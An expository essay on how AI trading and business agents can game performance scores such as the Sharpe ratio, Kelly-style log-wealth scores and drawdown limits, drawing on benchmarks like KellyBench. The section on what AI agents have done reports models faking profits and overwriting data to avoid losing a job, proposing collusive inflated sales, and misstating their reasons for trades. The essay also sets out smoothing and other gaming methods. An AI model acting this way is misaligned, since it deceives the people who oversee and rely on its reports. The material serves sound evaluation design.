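An agent can raise its Sharpe ratio by reporting the average of this month's return and last month's. Its long-run average return stays the same, but if returns in different months are unrelated, the variance halves. The standard deviation then falls by 29% and the Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. Averaging over three months raises the ratio by 73%.

For the agent with twelve monthly returns, the two-month average would raise the annual ratio from 1.46 to 3.1. The increase is larger than 41% mainly because the agent's good and bad months happened to alternate, and partly because half of the final month's loss drops out of the record.

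In 2004, Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov documented strong correlations between successive returns of hedge funds, a pattern that smoothing produces. They offered innocent explanations, including assets that rarely trade. If nobody traded an asset this month, the manager has to estimate its price, and last month's price is the natural starting point. But a manager can also smooth returns deliberately, as Rácz notes, by spreading a loss on a hard-to-value asset over several months.

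An AI agent running a shop has the same incentive whenever it values its own stock. Suppose its whole wealth is $10,000 of coffee, and the wholesale price falls by 10% in March and stays there. Accurate accounts would show a loss of $1,000 in March. An agent that is slow to adopt the new price might report a loss of $500 in March and another $500 in April. By the end of April its books are correct, so an audit of the final balance would find nothing wrong, but the reported volatility is too low.

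The obvious remedy is to have someone else value the stock. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which AI agents run six firms for 90 days. The simulation keeps the accounts and, at the end, values each firm's remaining stock at cost or the recent market price, whichever is lower. The market price is the median of the past two weeks' sales, up to a fixed ceiling, and it leaves out sales between any two firms that each sold to the other. An agent therefore can't raise its score by overvaluing its own stock. With real goods, an evaluator would need comparable sales from other shops, which may not exist for a new product.

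Lo's correction for correlated months, described in the previous section, also removes most of the benefit of smoothing. Two-month averaging creates a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring months, so the right annual multiplier is 2.5 instead of 3.46. This reduces the gain from smoothing from 41% to 2%. However, a correlation estimated from twelve months has a standard error of about 0.29, so smoothing can't be reliably detected in a one-year record.

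### What AI agents have done

The evidence so far comes from human funds. No study seems to have found an AI agent using any of these methods to raise its Sharpe ratio. The agents tested may have had little reason to try. In Alpha Arena, for example, their only goal was profit.

Agents that could have varied their risk strategically have mostly not done so. Wang gave models a margin account that let them hold stocks worth up to twice their equity, and none of them borrowed. They also didn't buy more in the replayed crash of 2020, although an agent trying to rescue its ratio would have. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two fleets of agents that managed money for six months. A slider fixed their leverage even though market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. Position sizes that ignored volatility were one of the main sources of loss, which looks like carelessness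 about risk rather than an attempt to game the ratio.

There is better evidence that AI agents will falsify accounts. In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four models from 2025 reported a company's results to its board. The models learned that they would lose the job if the company kept losing money, and that they might not be fully monitored. Every report was accurate in the two profitable years. In the three loss-making years, 31 of 60 reports contained a faked profit, and in 23 cases the model also overwrote the underlying data. With only five runs per model, the differences between models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between profitable and loss-making years. An agent that reports its own monthly returns could hide a loss in the same way.

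Sugiura and colleagues gave two competing coffee roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell each other goods at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. This scheme raises revenue and isn't smoothing, but it shows agents distorting the figure they will be judged on.

The best-documented inflation of AI agents' Sharpe ratios comes from testing them on periods before the model's knowledge cutoff, which can occur without bad intent. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), agents' ratios in replayed markets fall by 51% to 62% once the test moves past that cutoff.

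### The manipulation-proof measure

In 2007, Goetzmann and the same three colleagues proposed a score that an investor without information can't expect to improve by manipulation. Rácz lists four conditions the score must meet. It must be a single number, and it must depend on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund. An uninformed investor must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, but an informed one should be able to. The score must also be consistent with how prices form in a market in equilibrium.

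These conditions determine its shape. It must always rise when a return rises, unlike the Sharpe ratio in the example of the 20% month. It must be concave, meaning that each additional gain counts for less than the one before, so that pure gambling lowers the expected score. It must add up separate contributions from each period, so that what happened in January has no bearing on how much risk is worth taking in June. Finally, each contribution must be a power of that period's growth. The formula is

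Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ)]^(1−ρ) ).

Here rₜ is the return in period t before subtracting anything, fₜ is the Treasury bill return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. Risk aversion is ρ, and a higher value penalizes losses more heavily. The result is an annual rate. A fund that scores 5% is as good as a riskless investment paying five percentage points more than Treasury bills. Goetzmann and colleagues used values of ρ from 2 to 4. With ρ = 3, the agent with twelve monthly returns scores 11.0%.

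At ρ = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, but its limit is the average log growth per year above Treasury bills. If gₜ is the logarithm of (1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ) and ε is 1 − ρ, each term in the sum is e^(εgₜ), which is close to 1 + εgₜ when ε is small. The average of the terms is then about 1 plus ε times the average g, and the logarithm of that is about ε times the average g. Dividing by εΔt leaves the average g per year. At ρ = 1, the measure therefore ranks agents in the same way as the log-wealth score in the next section.

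Rácz's claim that smoothing can't improve the score is strictly true only at ρ = 1, where the monthly logarithms add up to a figure that depends only on the starting and final balances. At higher values of ρ, lower reported volatility still helps a little. For the agent with twelve monthly returns, halving the variance would raise the score by about 0.3 points at ρ = 3.

A bigger limitation is that the measure doesn't count a rare loss that hasn't happened yet. The agent that gains 1.01% a month scores 12.1% a year in 89% of one-year tests, whatever the value of ρ. In the other 11% it loses everything and, for any ρ of 1 or more, scores minus infinity. Those losses make its *expected* score terrible, but the guarantee covers only expected scores, and a leaderboard ranks agents on their actual records. The measure doesn't remove ordinary luck either. The roulette player who multiplied its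 money by 10 in one evening of a three-month test would score about 200% a year at a ρ of 3. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewards. Foster and Young proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward skill.

The *doubt ratio*, which Brown and colleagues derived from the same measure in 2010, can at least raise suspicion. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the reported returns, and is roughly twice the average return divided by the variance, plus one. It is about 40 for the agent with twelve monthly returns and about 200 for the agent with the hidden loss and a little noise, because only a very risk-averse investor who could earn 1% a month so safely would not borrow to invest more. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues found doubt ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and that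 other statistical tests also flagged 80% of the 34. But an honest agent with a small edge on thousands of independent trades would also have a very high doubt ratio.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to examine the agent's holdings and calculate how a market fall of, say, 30% would affect them. Asking the agent can't replace this check, because *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists cases in which trading agents hid or misstated their reasons for a trade.

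## Does Kelly-style betting and scoring reward good judgement?

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much gamblers should bet when they know something the bookmaker doesn't. The gambler in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while the bookmaker is still taking bets. The gambler should bet everything on every game if the wire is never wrong, but will eventually go broke doing so if it is sometimes wrong. For that case, Kelly proposed betting the share of the gambler's wealth that makes the wealth grow fastest in the long run, which gamblers now call the *Kelly fraction*.

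Suppose the bets pay even money and the wire is right 60% of the time. A gambler who bets a share f of current wealth has 1 + f times as much after a win and 1 − f times as much after a loss. After W wins and L losses, the multiple is (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles near 60%. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows per bet by about

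g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which means 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The gambler should bet 20% of current wealth each time. Wealth then grows by about 2.0% a bet and doubles roughly every 34 bets. For a bet that pays b dollars of profit per dollar with probability p, the same steps give

f = (bp − (1 − p)) / b,

which is the expected profit per dollar divided by the odds. For a fair bet it is zero.

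| Share of wealth bet each time | Log growth per bet | Typical multiple after 100 bets | Expected multiple after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

The last two columns differ so much because a few very lucky gamblers pull up the average. Betting everything gives the highest expected wealth, but only 0.6% of the gamblers who do it survive ten bets. The survivors end up with 1,024 times their original stake.

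At 40%, the gambler slowly loses money even though every bet is favorable. This is an easy mistake to make, because 40% is the Kelly fraction for someone who thinks the wire is right 70% of the time. Gamblers rarely know their edge exactly, so many bet a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, which is called *fractional Kelly*. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth and halves the swings. It also protects against overestimating the edge. A gambler who thinks the wire is right 70% of the time and bets half Kelly will bet 20%, which is the correct fraction here.

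The finance professor William Ziemba favors Kelly betting but acknowledges that it can lead to large losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) includes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%, starting from $1,000. Across 1,000 trials, the median final wealth was $17,269 for full Kelly and $8,043 for half Kelly. But 130 of the full Kelly trials ended without a profit, compared with 46 for half Kelly, and the worst full Kelly trial ended with $18.

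### Three uses in a test

An evaluator can use Kelly's idea to size an agent's bets, score its final wealth, or look for signs of competence in its record.

In the first design, the agent states a probability and the test's software makes the corresponding Kelly bet. The result then depends on how good the agent's forecasts are. Suppose the true probabilities are p\*, the agent believes p, and the odds imply q, with no bookmaker's margin. The expected log growth per bet is

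D(p\*, q) − D(p\*, p), where D(p\*, x) = Σ p\* × ln(p\*/x).

D measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth, so the agent's wealth grows if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's. In the example above, the market's 50% is 0.0201 from the true 60%. An agent that estimates 70% is 0.0226 away, and the difference is the small loss in the table. Because the agent supplies the probability, it can gamble by claiming to be 99% sure, and the software will then put 98% of its money on an even-money bet. The rule therefore needs a cap on the size of each bet.

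The second design uses the *log-wealth score*, ln(W/S), where W is final wealth and S is the stake. Breaking even scores 0, losing half the stake scores −0.69 and reaching Suleyman's 10x scores 2.3. If each agent has one run, this score ranks agents in the same order as the multiple, W/S. The logarithm matters only if the evaluator averages several runs, or if the agent knows about the score and changes its behavior.

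Averaging over runs estimates an agent's expected log-wealth score, which is never above zero for an agent with no edge. It is exactly zero only if the agent always ends with its original stake. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. A no-edge agent's multiple m averages 1, so m − 1 averages zero, and ln(m) is less than m − 1 except at m = 1, where they are equal. The agent that bets everything on a one in ten chance of 10x has an expected score of minus infinity. If it holds back 1% of its stake, its chance of 10x is still 9.9%, and its expected score is −3.9.

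But an agent's observed score can differ from its expected score. The agent in the previous section that gains 1.01% a month, with a 1% monthly risk of losing everything, has a 55% chance of surviving five one-year runs. If it does, its average score would be 0.12, even though it has no skill.

In the third design, graders read the agent's code and messages to check whether it sizes its bets sensibly. The result depends less on luck, but an agent can describe Kelly betting without doing it.

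### KellyBench

General Reasoning, an AI company, released a benchmark in April 2026 that combines the log-wealth score with grades for the agent's behavior. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an agent bets on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It starts with £220 (rescaled to £100,000 in the published results) and has access to match results since 1993, player statistics, past odds and a computer for building forecasting models.

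On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and odds and places at least one bet on who will win or on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and updated statistics. Its daily reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth, and these rewards add up to its log-wealth score for the season. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent without skill should expect to lose about 5% of what it bets.

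Each of five models played the season five times, and every model lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Average log-wealth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | about −0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | about −0.15 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | minus infinity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | minus infinity |
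| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | minus infinity |

Grady and colleagues' main table averages the returns, although the agents' reward was log wealth. The last column here is calculated from their results for individual runs. Ranking by log wealth keeps the top two in the same order but ties the other three at minus infinity, even though GLM-5 kept almost half its money on average and Kimi K2.5 kept only a tenth.

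The order of the top two means little, because a significance test on their daily results gave a p-value of 0.21. More runs would have helped, but one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and they don't look like the three that showed the best judgement. GPT-5.4's best run bet 8% of its money at a time and would have finished the season with a loss without one £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, which returned £86.40. Claude's best run relied on a forecasting model whose backtest showed a return of 9,858% because test data had leaked into the model's training. The run still made money, with quarter-Kelly bets capped at 8% of its wealth.

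Poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses. On the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the bookmakers. The opening match of one Claude run shows how bet sizing can limit the damage. Claude's forecasting model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds of seven to one implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have put 32% of Claude's money on Burnley. Claude used quarter Kelly and bet £17, or about 8%, which it lost. If the bookmaker's 12.5% was right, the smaller bet reduced expected log growth by less than a tenth as much as the full Kelly bet would have. Claude then noticed that its forecasts were poor and rebuilt the model around the bookmakers' odds. Its balance fell as low as £135 but ended the season at £219.

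Few runs showed this much judgement. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, but nine runs didn't size their bets by Kelly or any other principled method. In a separate failure category, seven runs contained Kelly code that the agent never called when it placed its bets. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 had a correct quarter-Kelly function but kept issuing garbled commands, one of which bet £251, 98% of its money, on Burnley against Luton. GLM-5 repeatedly wrote accurate critiques of its own forecasts and then carried on as before. Runs that kept updating their approach lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never did, though the stronger models also updated more.

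To grade this directly, Grady and colleagues wrote a 52-point rubric with advice from people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. An agent gets two points for using fractional Kelly, one for full Kelly and none for neither. It can also earn points for tracking changes in teams' strength, treating promoted teams separately, and allowing for false positives when it tries many strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models, with 26.5% of the points. About 55% of the runs that scored five points or fewer ended in ruin, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. The link between score and ruin is partly circular, because the rubric includes bet sizing.

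The rubric is also easier to satisfy once an agent has seen it. When Claude was given the rubric in advance in three runs, its score rose to 55% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. That improvement in returns is well within the spread between Claude's ordinary runs. A published rubric would probably measure how well agents follow a checklist, and Grady and colleagues have kept most of theirs private.

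They also gave two people a week each to build a betting model. One, who had two years' experience of modeling football, placed 39 bets and made a 5.1% profit. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The experienced modeler also scored 73% on the rubric. That score is better evidence of skill than the profit, because by the modeler's own probabilities the bets had a 38% chance of losing money. Dixon-Coles, a statistical method from 1997, lost 15.4%. It beat only three of the five AI models by Grady and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it beat all five.

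### A remembered season is a private wire

The 2023–24 season ended before the training cutoff of any of these models, so they may remember the results. Early in one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won that opening match 3–0, but that it had to rely on a forecasting model. Agents were told to follow a rules-based strategy or they would be banned from betting and lose all their money. Grady and colleagues found no sign of cheating in the transcripts, and the heavy losses support that finding.

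A leak could also be harder to detect. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67, and high-scoring seasons have fewer draws. An agent that remembered the season was high-scoring could leave out the usual upward adjustment for draws without saying why.

Even imperfect memory of past results can produce very large profits. In Wang's test of recall, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct direction of past stock moves 75% of the time. A gambler who was right that often, making even-money bets at the Kelly fraction of 50%, would grow by 0.13 in log wealth per bet. After 120 bets, the typical gambler would have more than six million times the starting stake. KellyBench tested models from early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. If one of those made a profit on this season, we couldn't tell from the profit alone whether the model had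 become better at forecasting or had remembered the results. General Reasoning plans to run a live version once models start to do well.

### How people do with a biased coin

Like language models, people bet badly. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would come up heads 60% of the time. Players could keep their winnings up to a $250 cap, which they learned about only when they were close to it.

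This maximum is ten times the stake, the same multiple as in Suleyman's test. There was time for about 300 flips, and simulated players who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money reached the maximum about 95% of the time. Of the real players, 21% reached it, counting everyone who got to $200. With a fair coin, a player would have had at most a 12.5% chance of reaching $200. Another 28% of the real players went bust, 18 players bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Only five had heard of Kelly betting, and two of them also did poorly.

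The 28% is close to KellyBench's 6 ruined runs in 25, but the people had a much easier task because they knew the odds, which favored them. They seem to have lacked consistency. Their average bet was about right, at 15% of their money, but they varied the size erratically.

There is some evidence that people can do better without learning the formula. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, subjects came close to maximizing the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses compounded, and the same subjects came close to maximizing expected wealth when gains and losses were additive.

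### Why the logarithm?

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly betting for decades. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1979, he concedes that someone who maximizes average log wealth will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who follows Samuelson's own taste for risk, if they play long enough. But he denied that this was a reason to do it, because being ahead most of the time is only one thing an investor might want. An investor who hates losses may reasonably prefer slower growth, and one who would love to be very rich may reasonably prefer a small chance of a fortune. Playing longer doesn't settle this, because the rare outcomes become more extreme as they become rarer.

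Kelly had already written that his reason for using the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used it because, when winnings carry over from one bet to the next, the logarithms add up and the law of large numbers applies to them. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* makes the same case at greater length, treating the expected logarithm as the growth rate of one person's wealth over time. Ziemba grants that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory and recommends fractional Kelly to people who want more safety.

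Samuelson seems to me the wrong name for a villain here, because a test designer can accept his point and still use the score.

Scoring agents by log wealth applies the same risk preference to all of them, which is fair as long as they know this in advance.

However, the score has to match the goal. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. Repeated runs of a money-earning test are similar if each starts with a fresh stake. If the evaluator averages the returns, as in KellyBench's headline table, an agent with an edge maximizes its expected score by betting everything every time. Over ten flips of the 60% coin, betting everything multiplies the stake by 6.2 on average, while Kelly betting multiplies it by 1.5.

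A target such as Suleyman's $1 million also rewards larger bets when time is short. A Kelly bettor who wins all ten flips ends with 6.2 times its starting stake, so it can't reach 10x. An agent that bets everything, or just enough to reach the target when that is less, gets there 19% of the time. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* calculates the strategy that maximizes expected winnings in Haghani and Dewey's game, where winnings are capped at $250. With $25 and three or fewer flips left, the player should bet everything on the first flip. With 300 flips, the first bets are small, and perfect play earns $246.61 on average, only a few dollars more than a sensible version of Kelly betting.

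### Ruin and penny bets

If an agent loses all its money in one run, its average log-wealth score is minus infinity, however well it did in the others. The score is also extremely sensitive to small sums when an agent has almost nothing left. An agent that loses all but one penny of its £220 scores −10 for that run, and losing the last penny would lower its average by more than any profit in other runs could raise it. Grady and colleagues don't give a minimum score for a run in which the agent loses everything.

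A minimum score would fix this. If the minimum is −1 or lower, an agent with no edge still can't raise its expected score above zero by gambling, because the score with the minimum applied never exceeds m − 1. With a minimum of −0.5, it could. However, an agent that is already doing badly can still gain from gambling. If the minimum is −3, an agent with 6% of its stake left can raise its expected score from −2.8 to −2.6 by betting everything on a fair coin.

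The opposite strategy is to risk almost nothing. KellyBench requires a bet every matchday so that agents can't sit out the season, but it allows bets of a penny. An agent that bet one penny on each of the 120 matchdays and lost every time would be down £1.20, or 0.5%. It would still have beaten the AI researcher and every model's average.

One GPT-5.4 run did something close to this. It used about 160 commands to build and test its forecasts, found them slightly less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. This was good judgment, since the Kelly fraction for an agent without an edge is zero. But an agent that never looked at the data could earn the same score, much as GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Make Me a Million-Bench* without making a sale. An evaluator could tell the two agents apart by including some bets known to be good, like the biased coin, so that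 an agent that always abstains would miss out on their gains.

Dividing log growth by its volatility, as in a Sharpe ratio, would make abstaining even more attractive. For the 60% coin, *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* finds that this ratio is highest when the gambler bets nothing, because volatility falls faster than growth as the bets get smaller.

### Businesses have no posted odds

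Kelly thought his theory might apply to other economic activities if people could reinvest their profits and vary how much they put into each investment. A business can usually reinvest its profits, but it often can't choose exactly how much to invest. For example, a factory may have a minimum order, and an agent can't open a shop with an arbitrarily small investment.

The agent also has to guess its chances of success. Suppose it thinks a new product has a 30% chance of returning five times its cost, and will otherwise lose everything. The odds are four to one, so the Kelly fraction is 12.5%. If the real chance is 20%, the Kelly fraction is zero. A bettor can check such an estimate against the bookmaker's odds and hundreds of earlier matches, but one product launch can't show whether 30% or 20% was right. Fractional Kelly reduces the loss from a wrong estimate, but it doesn't help the agent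 find out that the estimate was wrong.

Even with known odds, Kelly betting needs many bets to show its advantage. A Kelly bettor needs about 260 flips of the 60% coin to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who didn't bet, and about 1,050 to have the same chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that it takes especially long in risky undertakings, and names many business ventures as typical cases. An agent with a few months and one shop may make only a handful of decisions that matter as much as one of these bets.

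The log-wealth score is easier to transfer, since it needs only the stake and a fair valuation of what the agent has at the end. Graders can also apply the idea behind Kelly's rule without calculating a fraction, by checking whether the agent limits its bets while its edge is uncertain. For example, an agent might order 50 units to test demand and order more only after they sell. An agent that spends the whole stake on its first idea fails this check, even if the idea works.

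## Do drawdown limits stop an agent from gambling?

Under a drawdown limit, an agent fails the test if its wealth falls too far below its highest point so far, even if it later wins the money back. Drawdown is the size of that fall as a share of the high point, and the *maximum drawdown* is the largest drawdown during the run. If an agent's wealth goes from $100,000 to $150,000, down to $126,000 and then up to $160,000, its maximum drawdown is 16%, because $126,000 is 16% below $150,000.

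A *fixed* limit measures losses from the starting stake. Under a fixed 20% limit, an agent that starts with $100,000 fails if it ever has less than $80,000. A *trailing* limit measures losses from the highest point so far, so the floor rises as the agent reaches new highs and never falls. Once the agent has reached $150,000, a trailing 20% limit puts the floor at $120,000. An agent that goes from $100,000 to $500,000 and then drops to $150,000 passes the fixed limit but fails the trailing one.

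### A winning gamble has no drawdown

An agent that bets its whole stake at nine to one and wins goes from $100,000 to $1 million in one step. Its wealth never falls, so its maximum drawdown is zero. If the bet loses, the drawdown is 100%, but the agent has missed the target anyway. If evaluators check the limit only against the record of balances, they therefore fail only gamblers that have already lost. An agent with no edge has a 10% chance of reaching 10x with or without the limit.

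The drawdown limit also fails to catch the agent with the hidden 1% monthly risk of losing everything, because that agent has no drawdown in 89% of one-year tests.

A recorded limit is better at catching agents that trade recklessly over many decisions. All six models in the first season of Alpha Arena would have failed a trailing 20% limit, even Qwen and DeepSeek, which finished with a profit after losing most of their earlier gains. Weak risk control seems to be common among trading agents. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran six models in live markets for US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and concluded that most managed risk poorly.

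But a drawdown limit can also stop an agent that is correcting its mistakes. A 20% limit would have ended the KellyBench run in which Claude rebuilt its forecasts and won back almost all of its losses.

### Limiting what the agent can lose

To stop the lucky gamble, the test's software has to act before the bet is placed. It can reject any position that could lose more than the agent's remaining allowance, which is its current wealth minus the floor. With a stake of $100,000 and a 20% limit, the allowance starts at $20,000. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) proves that a trailing limit is certain to hold if and only if, at every step, the worst possible combined loss on all positions, plus trading costs, does not exceed the allowance.

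This rule greatly reduces what luck can achieve. Write S for the stake, d for the limit and p for the chance that an agent with no edge finishes with at least m times its stake. When it succeeds it has at least mS, and when it fails it still has at least (1 − d)S. Fair bets leave its expected wealth at S, so

S ≥ p × mS + (1 − p) × (1 − d)S,

which rearranges to

p ≤ d / (m − 1 + d).

For a 10x target and a 20% drawdown limit, the maximum chance of reaching the target by gambling is 2.2%. This is the 1/m rule applied to a smaller stake. The agent can gamble with only $20,000, and it has to turn that into $920,000 to hold $1 million in total, a multiple of 46. A single $20,000 bet at 45 to one reaches the maximum exactly.

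A trailing limit doesn't lower this maximum, since the floor hasn't moved when the agent makes its first bet. It matters for an agent that makes many small bets, because the floor follows each gain upward. Suppose the agent is at its peak and wants to raise that peak by a small share ε before it falls by d. With fair bets, it manages this with probability d/(d + ε), so its chance of failing is about ε/d. It needs about ln(m)/ε such steps to reach m times its stake. Its chance of surviving them all is

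(1 − ε/d)^(ln(m)/ε) ≈ e^(−ln(m)/d) = m^(−1/d).

For 10x and a 20% limit, that is 1 in 100,000.

| Limit | Chance of 10x with one long shot | Chance of 10x with many small bets, trailing limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

Even-money bets fall in between. If an agent under a trailing 20% limit stakes the full 20% on every bet, each win increases its balance by 20% and the first loss ends its run. It has to win 13 times in a row to reach 10x, which happens 1 time in 8,192.

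A gambler will therefore choose the long shot, so the test needs another rule to prevent this. One option is to cap the share of total profit that can come from a single day. With a cap of half, the gambler must win two long shots, and its chance of passing under a trailing 20% limit falls from 2.2% to 0.8%. With a cap of a tenth, the chance is about 1 in 2,500. But an agent with one excellent deal would also fail.

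To enforce the limit, the software must calculate the worst possible loss on each position. This is easy when the agent buys shares or places a bet, because it can't lose more than it paid. It is harder when the agent sells options or sells a stock short, because the loss on an uncovered call or a short sale has no ceiling. The software would have to block such positions or require the agent to hold something that caps the loss. Where the worst loss is known, the rule also restrains the agent with the hidden rare loss. That agent can risk only a fifth of its wealth each month, so its gain in a lucky year shrinks from 12.8% to 2.5%, though its record for that year would still show no drawdown despite the risk.

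Many trading platforms use a simpler method and close an agent's positions once its losses reach the limit. This works if prices move gradually. If the price jumps, the position closes at a loss larger than the limit, and a roulette bet can't be closed while the ball is rolling.

### What the limit costs a skilled agent

Even a skilled agent has losing streaks, so it will often breach a tight drawdown limit and fail the test. How often it fails depends on how much it bets. The standard model assumes that prices move continuously and that the agent continually adjusts its position to keep its bet at a constant share c of the Kelly fraction.

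If the agent's annual Sharpe ratio is s, the logarithm of its wealth grows by s²(c − c²/2) a year, with a volatility of cs. A quantity that drifts upward at rate ν with volatility v ever falls by a distance a with probability e^(−2νa/v²). For this agent, 2ν/v² is 2/c − 1, and a fall to a share x of the stake is a distance of −ln(x). The chance that its wealth ever falls to that share is therefore

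x^(2/c − 1).

The Sharpe ratio has cancelled out. A more skilled agent is no safer, because its Kelly fraction is larger and it bets more.

At full Kelly, an agent has an 80% chance of falling 20% below its stake at some point. Half Kelly lowers this to 51% and quarter Kelly to 21%. To keep the risk below 5%, the agent has to bet about a seventh of Kelly. These figures are for unlimited time, and the risk is lower in a short test.

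A trailing limit is much harsher because it rises with every new high. An agent that bets a constant share of Kelly forever is certain to have a 20% drawdown eventually, so passing depends on reaching the target first. For an agent with an edge, repeating the small-step argument gives the chance of doing so as m^(−k/((1 − d)^(−k) − 1)), where k is 2/c − 1.

| Bet size | Chance of ever falling 20% below the stake | Chance of 10x before a 20% drawdown |
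|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 80% | 0.01% |
| Half Kelly | 51% | 0.07% |
| Quarter Kelly | 21% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of Kelly | 1.4% | 53% |

The gambler who stakes $20,000 at 45 to one has a 2.2% chance of success, which is higher than a skilled agent's chance when betting at quarter Kelly or above. So a trailing 20% limit can favor the gambler unless there is also a rule against long shots.

A skilled agent can do better by varying its bet size. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) summarizes Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou's rule for the fastest long-run growth under a trailing limit. The agent applies the Kelly fraction only to its wealth above the floor. Under a 20% limit, it bets a fifth of the full Kelly bet when its wealth is at its peak, and less as it gets closer to the floor. In the continuous model, it never hits the floor.

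The limit slows growth. Each time an unrestricted Kelly bettor's peak rises by 1%, this agent's peak rises by about 0.2%, so its long-run growth rate is a fifth of the unrestricted rate. By the time it reaches 10x, the same market moves would have taken the unrestricted bettor to 100,000 times the stake. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 3 typically takes about half a year to reach 10x at full Kelly, and about two and a half years under the limit. To reach 10x in three months, it would typically need a Sharpe ratio of 9.6, compared with 4.3 without the limit. Suleyman's original target of 10x in a few months is hardly compatible with a trailing 20% limit, at least for a trader.

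Hsieh notes that the Grossman–Zhou rule is no longer optimal when agents adjust their positions at intervals, as real agents do. But Hsieh also proves that the best policy that sizes positions by the allowance has an expected return at least as high as that of any policy that bets a fixed share of wealth and stays within the same limit.

*On Kelly Betting* (2017) shows how much a drawdown limit can change the best bet. In its example, a gambler can repeatedly make a bet that has a 95% chance of gaining 15% and a 5% chance of losing 95% of the stake. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler bets two thirds of their wealth each time, and the expected maximum drawdown is about 90%. Limiting the expected maximum drawdown to 20% reduces the best bet to about a tenth of wealth, and log growth falls from 4.0% to 0.9% per bet. The limit applies only to the average, so some gamblers who follow it would still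 have drawdowns of more than 20%.

### How trading firms test people

Proprietary trading firms have used loss limits on human applicants for years. These firms let outsiders trade with the firm's money and share the profits, but usually only after an evaluation in a simulated account. According to Topstep's *The Best Futures Prop Firm*, an applicant has to make $3,000 without losing $2,000 to get a $50,000 account, or $9,000 without losing $4,500 to get a $150,000 account.

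The limit combines the fixed and trailing kinds. According to Topstep's *What is the Maximum Loss Limit*, it rises with the account's end-of-day balance until it reaches the starting balance, and then stays there. An applicant with $50,000 starts with a floor of $48,000. After a $500 gain on the first day, the floor is $48,500, and it doesn't come down if the applicant loses the $500 the next day. Losses on open positions count. If such a loss takes the balance to $47,750 while the floor is still $48,000, Topstep closes the position, and the applicant has failed even if the price recovers during the sale and leaves $48,050 in the account.

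These conditions are fairly easy to meet by luck. Only $2,000 of the $50,000 is at risk, so the applicant effectively has to turn $2,000 into $5,000. By the 1/m rule, someone with no edge could do this 40% of the time if the floor never moved and one bet were enough. Topstep tries to prevent applicants from passing on a single bet. Its *Trading Combine Parameters* tells them to keep their best day below half of the profit target, and nobody can pass in one day.

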